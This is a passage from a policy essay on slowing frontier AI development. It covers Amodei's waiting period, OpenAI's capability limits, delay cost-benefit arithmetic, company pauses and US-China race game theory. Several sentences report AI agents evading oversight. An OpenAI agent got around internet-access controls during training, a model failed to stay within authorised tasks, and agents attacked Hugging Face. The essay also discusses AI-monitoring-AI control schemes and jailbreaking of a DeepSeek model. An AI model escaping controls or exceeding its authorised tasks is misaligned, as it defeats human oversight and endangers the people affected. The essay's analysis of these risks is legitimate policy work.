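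This is a good argument for slowing down late rather than early, but nobody knows when it is late enough. Someone who keeps waiting for more informative models may find that the most informative one is already too capable to study safely.

### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarised them:

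1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
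5. Beyond certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could go further in most areas. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei would set it at 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it substantially. During that time a company could not use the new model to make future frontier models more capable, so people could study it before it helped build its successor. The company's staff could presumably continue their research with the previous model, so the rule would keep automated research one model generation behind without stopping it.

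Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the rule would slow AI progress more when progress is faster. When a new generation of AI takes a year to build, a wait of two or three months changes little. In the faster case of the feedback model described earlier, the tenth doubling would take less than two months, so a 90-day wait would slow progress considerably.

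Anthropic's voluntary version is a wait of only 14 days. Häggström calculated that if AI were six generations away from the point of no return, six such waits would add 84 days. The same calculation gives about 12 to 18 months for the proposed law, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. Both totals are upper limits, because research would continue during each wait.

METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so a 90-day wait would leave time for one such study, but a 60-day wait would not. A company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait. If a law did the same, somebody would have to decide which research counts as safety work, and that would be hard because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

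Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposal is far too weak because nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model could become, so official approval might amount to "safety-washing". That is a serious objection to rules that depend on passing tests, but it applies less to a fixed waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to certify a model as safe.

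Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but objects to the assumption behind it that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without much argument. He also criticises Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices so that rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices.

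### Limiting how far AI outstrips people

Later on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

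Amodei's waiting period would slow AI down, but a company that always waited 90 days could eventually build a system of any ability. Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI could become, at least for a time. To do that, they would need a way to measure how far AI is above people, and their main candidate is perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. If it gave the pieces that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

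perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and takes little computation, but to compare models, companies have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways the models divide it into pieces. A model that saw the text in training will also look better than it is. Much of the progress since 2024 came from training models to reason and use tools, which can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

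Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time predicted text better than people did. Judged by perplexity alone, AI surpassed people years before it could do most of their work. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and any comparison with people would have to be based mostly on those.

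Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked the head of one of the largest AI companies for wishing that somebody would slow AI down. OpenAI answers that it wants shared standards because it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable ones.

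### Going faster

Jensen Huang rejected Amodei's September call, although Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had backed it within hours, according to Parekh. Huang had argued on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that constant talk of doom discourages the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. Some safety work does come from ordinary product development, since customers want models that are reliable and follow instructions. But investment in AI was at a record level when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

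In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen proposed that governments let AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can. He would counter misuse by enforcing existing laws and giving defenders AI too. This defense could work against cyberattacks, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair weak points. It is less convincing for pandemics, since new vaccines would still need trials.

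A pause can also backfire if companies stop training models but keep buying chips, because the first company to resume can make a sudden jump in capability. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman gave this as a reason to develop AGI sooner, while there were fewer spare chips and progress would be more gradual. His argument has weakened because companies, including OpenAI, have since bought enormous numbers of chips anyway. The risk of a sudden jump is still a reason to prefer a slowdown that limits chips as well as training.

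Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to the power that pacing would give regulators. He complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Amodei himself fears that governments will misuse powerful AI. An agency able to block any model could favour obedient companies or exempt the government's own projects. Courts and public reporting could limit that danger, but the proposal would need to include them.

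The most common argument for speed is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Whether that is true depends on how far ahead American companies are and how China would respond.

### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen is right that a delay could cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives. This is true even if the cures arrive gradually, because the delay moves the whole process back by a year, although most of the cost would come later. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by

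30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37 percentage points.

How hard that is to achieve depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Probability of extinction without the delay | Share of the risk that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | More than all of it |

Someone who agrees with Hubinger should accept a year's delay even if it makes AI only slightly safer, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject it however well the companies use the time. Huang puts the risk at zero, at least until 2030, so to him a delay looks like pure loss. Both sides want to save lives, and much of their disagreement over whether slowing AI is "murder" is about the size of the risk.

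Preventing half of all deaths is also a very optimistic assumption. If AI prevented a tenth of them, the break-even point would fall from 0.37 to about 0.07 points. Counting years of life instead of deaths also lowers it, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI prevented half of deaths and the people it saved lived another 15 years on average, while the average person alive today had 40 years left, the break-even point would be about 0.14 points. It would return to 0.37 if AI gave everyone the same very long life, because the old would then lose as much by dying as the young.

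#### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might live if humanity spread through the universe, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Even if extinction would prevent only 100 billion future lives, the break-even point in the sum above falls from 0.37 to about 0.03 percentage points.

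On that view, almost any delay that improves safety is worthwhile. But the view treats people never being born as a loss comparable to death, which many philosophers reject. It also faces the objection Loi and colleagues raised against longtermists, that nobody can measure such tiny changes in risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asked what would be best for people who already exist. He supposed that they have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases their expected lifespan as long as

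(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 97%.

Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Most people would surely refuse an operation that was 90% likely to kill them this year, even for a small chance of living a thousand years. He also tried versions in which each extra year of life is worth less than the last, and found that high risks were still often worth taking.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Delay is a third option, and building superintelligence may become safer in the meantime. In many of his models, Bostrom found it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei's argument about timing is similar, since in both cases researchers learn most from a system close to the dangerous one.

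The calculation also shows when a delay should end. Suppose the first year reduces the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25. If only people alive now count, the expected number of lives saved exceeds the number lost in the first two years but not in the third. If the delay does not reduce the risk, 30 million people die for nothing. A delay could even increase the risk, for example if careful companies wait while a careless one catches up. An indefinite halt is therefore hard to justify on this calculation unless future generations count or safety research keeps making rapid progress.

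The calculation leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out other catastrophes that advanced AI might prevent, such as a natural pandemic, and including those would weaken the case.

### What companies have done so far

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it halted part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got around controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In November it said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It referred to the pause in the past tense but did not say when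 it ended. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent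 commitments.

These pauses show that a company can slow down without collapsing, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will do so when it would seriously harm their business. All of them were short and voluntary. Anthropic had released two frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so it paused releases just after its latest products had reached customers. Freedom Bunker pointed out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, which is a reason to doubt that many companies would accept a year's delay unless a law required it.

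### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect that AI companies issue warnings to advertise their products, raise their share prices or obtain rules that keep out competitors. Scientific American reported that sceptics see Anthropic's statements about self-improvement as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

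Andreessen made the charge about regulation in his 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. He compares people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and companies that want protection from start-ups to the bootleggers.

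A frightening claim about a product could also advertise it, but there is better evidence against the theory that Amodei's warnings are marketing than for it. He was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Bengio, an academic who doesn't run a frontier AI company, gives warnings of similar strength, as does Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose about 8% early on the day it came out, according to Parekh. One day's rise is weak evidence of a motive, especially as the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

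The charge of regulatory capture deserves more weight. Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, so they would spare small companies. Le Pogam replies that large companies with many lawyers would still write the rules and then shut others out. But some of the rules could hurt the leaders, because rivals could catch up while a leading company has to wait at a capability threshold for its safeguards to improve.

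Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called Amodei's essay very good but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he hopes he is wrong. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles a top priority. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 to improve the chances of legislation. If a strict bill appears, whether Anthropic's lobbyists support or oppose it will be better evidence of the company's position than any essay.

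Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies.

### Handing decisions to AI

People could follow all these rules and still lose control by letting AI make more and more of their decisions. In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies began to argue about this in public. Critics call the idea that people should let AI take charge "handoverism".

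Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. He argued that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only practical know-how and the chance to experiment. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported his view that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He concluded that AI could soon automate its own improvement and outpace people's ability to understand or monitor it. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quoted him urging the industry to leave its "default path" and reject "a 'handover' of society to AI".

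Wang generalizes too quickly from mathematics to AI research, since research ideas are much harder to check than proofs, and the know-how he treats as a detail could take years to acquire. His claim that superintelligence is not inevitable is more convincing, since companies choose whether to build it. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian favors stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating a deal with China.

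The next day Wang wrote that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Auditors might find such a rule easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because they could measure how a company divides its chips. The rule would also suit Meta, which has billions of users.

On 25 November Axios reported that executives at rival companies were resisting the idea, which they associated with Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In a reply that Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that people have claimed for thousands of years that autocrats decide faster and better, but that even if that were true, it would not justify giving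 up legitimacy and self-determination.

Amodei distinguishes between an AI governing and an AI doing a job. In his view, an AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish isn't running the world, and such work could save many lives. He is more cautious about AI research, and Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it would be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Mowshowitz found that all this matched Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to a contrary view was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation.

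The distinction is sensible, but it is harder to draw when the job is a government official's. If a minister approves every recommendation from a system whose reasoning nobody in the ministry can follow, the system is making the decisions, even though the minister still holds office and voters can still remove the government. Democratic control would then require officials who understand the advice well enough to reject it, which becomes harder as AI becomes more capable. Altman and Brockman's limit addresses this problem more directly than a waiting period does.

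Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks people will quickly lose control if AI development continues as it is. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. It also depends on knowing which systems are trustworthy, a problem alignment researchers have yet to solve. Mowshowitz concludes that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that the only better course he knows of is not to build it.

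An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" argued that good intentions might not be enough to prevent a handover to AI. Opposing one in principle is easy, he wrote, but betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, and organisations end up giving it more and more of themselves. If he is right, few companies will keep insisting on human decisions unless their rivals must too.

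## Does competition with China justify going faster?

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, much of Washington's reply was about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge if it had a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should answer for what they create, but that the country had to stay ahead. Both remarks appeared in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump also opposed slowing down because he thought the country must not lose its lead.

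Amodei takes the problem seriously too. Speaking to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, in February 2025, he called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down "absolutely correct". In September 2026 he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down.

The race argument has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive or lasting advantage over the others.
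2. China is close behind and would keep going if the United States slowed.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger that comes from hurrying.

### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use the term, although their argument depends on AI being able to give a superpower that kind of advantage.

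In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He writes that a rival only three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

But the Marines would win because they had rifles and ammunition. AI geniuses would still need factories to build their weapons, and they would also have to overcome a rival's nuclear forces. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. The comparison isn't exact, since American leaders had few bombs and didn't want another world war, whereas a government might use an AI lead without killing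 anyone.

China is not three years behind, either. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress sped up dramatically. In the faster case of the feedback model described earlier, a seven-month lead equals little more than half a doubling of capability at the start. By the tenth doubling, it equals about six doublings, or a 64-fold advantage. People who doubt that AI can improve itself so quickly have much less reason to think every month is vital.

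National power also depends on what a country does with its models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, from May 2026, describes a continuing contest with no finish line. It ranks the quality of the models first, but says that adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability matter too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, describes China's strategy as a "fast follow", in which its companies would accept models a year or two behind America's while China put AI into robots, drones and missiles more quickly. If that strategy works, America could lose despite having better models. The remedy would be to adopt AI faster, and slowing the training of new models need not prevent that.

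### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six months and a year behind the best American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that they lagged by "several months or more". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has put the gap at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Other figures are very different. Global Times cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a gap of only 2.7%, while the Institute for Progress calculated that America's advantage in computing power should put it about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that calculation and Epoch AI's figure of an average seven-month gap.

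| Estimate by | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Time between the public releases of comparable models |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure, plus two months for models that American companies hold back |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Scores on dozens of tests |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgement |
| Institute for Progress | About 13 months | The lead that computing power alone should produce |
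| Stanford AI Index | 2.7% | Overall performance of the top models |

Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's figure. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for a time, whereas Chinese companies tend to publish theirs quickly. An estimate based on release dates doesn't account for that difference.

Stanford's reports have based this comparison on ratings from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, so the percentage isn't a length of time. With ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% means people prefer the top model about 56% of the time. Someone judging short answers may not notice a difference that matters a lot in a week-long programming task. The figure is therefore weak evidence that China has nearly caught up in the abilities that worry governments, though it is good evidence that Chinese chatbots are pleasant to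 use.

### Would China keep going if America slowed?

The 13-month estimate is higher than the measured gap because Chinese companies benefit from the work of American ones. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies close about half of the resulting gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

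ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Chinese companies can use methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and they can buy training data at a much lower price a few months after American companies do. If this help matters as much as ChinaTalk says, an American slowdown would slow China too, whether or not Beijing wanted it to.

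American companies could also give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead, if each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each adding about three months. Holding finished models back from the public for six months might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them.

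These estimates rest on little evidence, including a few distillation experiments that DeepSeek published. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. It is difficult for AI companies to hide agents' programming work from copiers, because customers have to see the code and the steps that produced it. If companies did prevent copying, China would fall further behind, but its progress would depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

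Chinese companies would also stop benefiting from following American ones once they caught up. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies somehow kept up their present pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If the American companies stopped altogether, it would last about seven. After that, China would have to make its own advances with far fewer chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* projected that the American advantage in chips would last until at least 2027, even if smuggling continued and China pooled nearly all of its chips.

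China might also choose to slow down, particularly if its leaders aren't trying to build superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, safety rules would have so little effect that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America's position, though people in the American debate often treat every such rule as if it would give China the lead. A small effect is plausible for testing and reporting requirements, which take weeks, but not for a halt lasting years.

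### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the added danger?

Anthropic gives two main reasons to worry about a Chinese lead. The first is Amodei's fear that AI would let a dictatorship do without the people who enforce its orders. The company cites the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and biometric data against people in Xinjiang. The second is that the Chinese armed forces could start using a new AI ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build something like Claude Mythos, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

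*2028* also compares safety practices. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse, but weaker evidence about whether their developers would lose control of a superintelligence, since American companies don't know how to prevent that either.

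*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else, and notes that Amodei thinks the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. *China won't win the AI race* calls the Chinese state only mildly more authoritarian than the American one, and imagines the US government using AI to automatically impose financial sanctions on people whose opinions it dislikes. "Mildly" is hard to accept, because Americans can still vote out their government and sue it. But there is a real danger that a democracy will misuse AI, as Amodei himself has warned.

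To compare the two dangers, give a future led by America a value of 100 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of leading from 70% to 80%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. If a future led by China is worth 50, then slowing and racing have almost the same expected value:

0.95 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) ≈ 81

0.90 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50) = 81

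Racing scores higher than slowing (72 against 66.5) if a Chinese lead is as bad as a catastrophe, but lower (86 against 89) if a Chinese lead is worth 80. Someone can think a Chinese lead would be very bad and still oppose racing, as long as they think extinction would be considerably worse.

### A game between two countries

That calculation leaves out how each country responds to the other. Suppose two equally capable countries must each decide whether to race or go slowly. The winner gets 100, the loser gets 0, and in a tie each gets 50. If there is a disaster, neither country gets a prize and both suffer a loss. The probability of disaster is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 25% if both race.

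| Choices | Chance of disaster | Expected result if disaster costs 100 | Expected result if disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5% | 42.5 each | 27.5 each |
| One races, one slows | 20% | 60 for the racer, −20 for the other | 0 for the racer, −80 for the other |
| Both race | 25% | 12.5 each | −62.5 each |

For example, a country that races alone when disaster costs 100 can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

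At that cost, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets 60 rather than 42.5 if the other slows, and 12.5 rather than −20 if the other races. So both race and get 12.5, though each would get 42.5 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise. The two countries would need a way to detect cheating and punish it.

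If the loss from disaster is set at 400, a country does better by slowing when the other slows (27.5, against 0 for racing), but still does better by racing when the other races (−62.5, against −80 for slowing). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each country is willing to slow if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, it should slow if it thinks the chance of that is more than 39%.

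The dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 217. Above 750, a country should slow down even if it is certain the other will race, because joining the race adds more danger than winning is worth. The same technology can therefore produce any of these games, depending on how bad the two governments think a disaster would be. In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other.

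Each country also needs to know what the other believes. If one estimates the harm at 400 and the other at 100, the less worried country will race, and the other will then race too. Two worried governments can also end up racing if each mistakenly thinks the other isn't worried.

### A larger lead as time to slow down

The two countries in this game are equally capable, which makes slowing look more dangerous than it would be for a country far ahead. If America were going to win whatever it did, it would do better by slowing, even if disaster meant a loss of only 100. Slowing would get it 90 rather than 60 if China also slowed, and 60 rather than 50 if China raced.

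In November 2026, Amodei argued that tighter export controls would preserve America's lead and let companies develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping those controls.

Anthropic's *2028* sets out two possible futures. In one, Washington has cut off China's access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres and stopped its companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling cheaper systems abroad. Companies on both sides then feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and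 governments hesitate to regulate.

This argument depends heavily on how far America is ahead of China. If China didn't slow, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment would use up a 6-to-12-month lead, but a 24-month lead could cover it. A 60-to-90-day wait would fit within today's lead, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

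But a national lead doesn't give any one company time to slow down, because a company that waits a year will fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese one overtakes it. American companies can use the lead to slow down only if a law or an agreement binds them all. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and American companies are still releasing dramatically better models. No one in the scenario uses the lead to slow down, although Amodei called for a slowdown four months later.

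#### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled the value of a lead in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by giving up some safety, and the winner avoids a disaster with probability *s*.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. Let *e* measure how hostile they are. At *e* = 0 a team is just as happy if its rival wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. To overtake, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting its rival to overtake is therefore

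*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader avoids disaster 20% of the time against a bitter enemy, 40% of the time if *e* is 0.5, and always if *e* is 0.2 or less.

This supports Amodei's claim that a bigger lead can allow more safety. It also shows how his policy could fail. Suppose chip controls increase America's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resentment they cause doubles *e* from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 50% to 37.5%. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, so the model can't show whether the controls help overall. It does show that anyone defending them on safety grounds has to consider their effect on hostility as well as on the lead.

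Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about one another's abilities. A team that learns it is narrowly behind may cut corners to catch up. Inspections meant to build trust could therefore also encourage teams to cut corners if they revealed that the race was close.

### Pretext and self-fulfilling belief

Some critics think companies use China mainly as an excuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was testifying after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government and had jogged around Tiananmen Square.

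This history is a reason to be suspicious when a company mentions China to avoid a rule. That suspicion applies less to Anthropic, since Amodei also asks for laws that would restrict his own company. Global Times quoted a different accusation from Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic would gain if Washington held back Chinese companies that offer similar models more cheaply. But Global Times speaks for a government that wants the chips, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which is at least some evidence against Ma's claim.

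*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of taking its beliefs about China on faith. That criticism is too harsh on Anthropic's claims about chips, for which the company cites a good deal of evidence. It is fairer to the claim that China will cooperate on safety most readily when America is far ahead, since *2028* offers almost no evidence for it. The Cold War provides examples for and against that claim. Washington and Moscow agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America had a large lead in warheads, but they limited long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

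A race can be self-fulfilling even if both sides are sincere. In the stag hunt, both countries race if each expects the other to, and each then sees the other's racing as proof that it was right. The American atomic bomb project began partly from fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist there, left because his reason for joining was gone. Hardly anyone else left, and within five years the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

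Even if Americans helped start the AI race by believing they were already in one, that wouldn't make it safe for America to stop alone, because Chinese companies are now training advanced models. But it would be a good reason to find out what Beijing intends before assuming the worst.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed another way to restrain a race. They argued that any country close to sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it used the system against them or lost control of it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb the data centres. If every government expects this,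 none should try to gain sole control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and said it already described the position of the great powers. To make that position more stable, the paper suggested that governments say clearly which projects would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities.

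The threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing even if the sabotage might fail. In the game above, when the loss from disaster is 100, a country that races alone expects a payoff of 60. A 30% chance that sabotage would leave it with nothing would lower that to 42, slightly less than the 42.5 it gets when both countries slow down.

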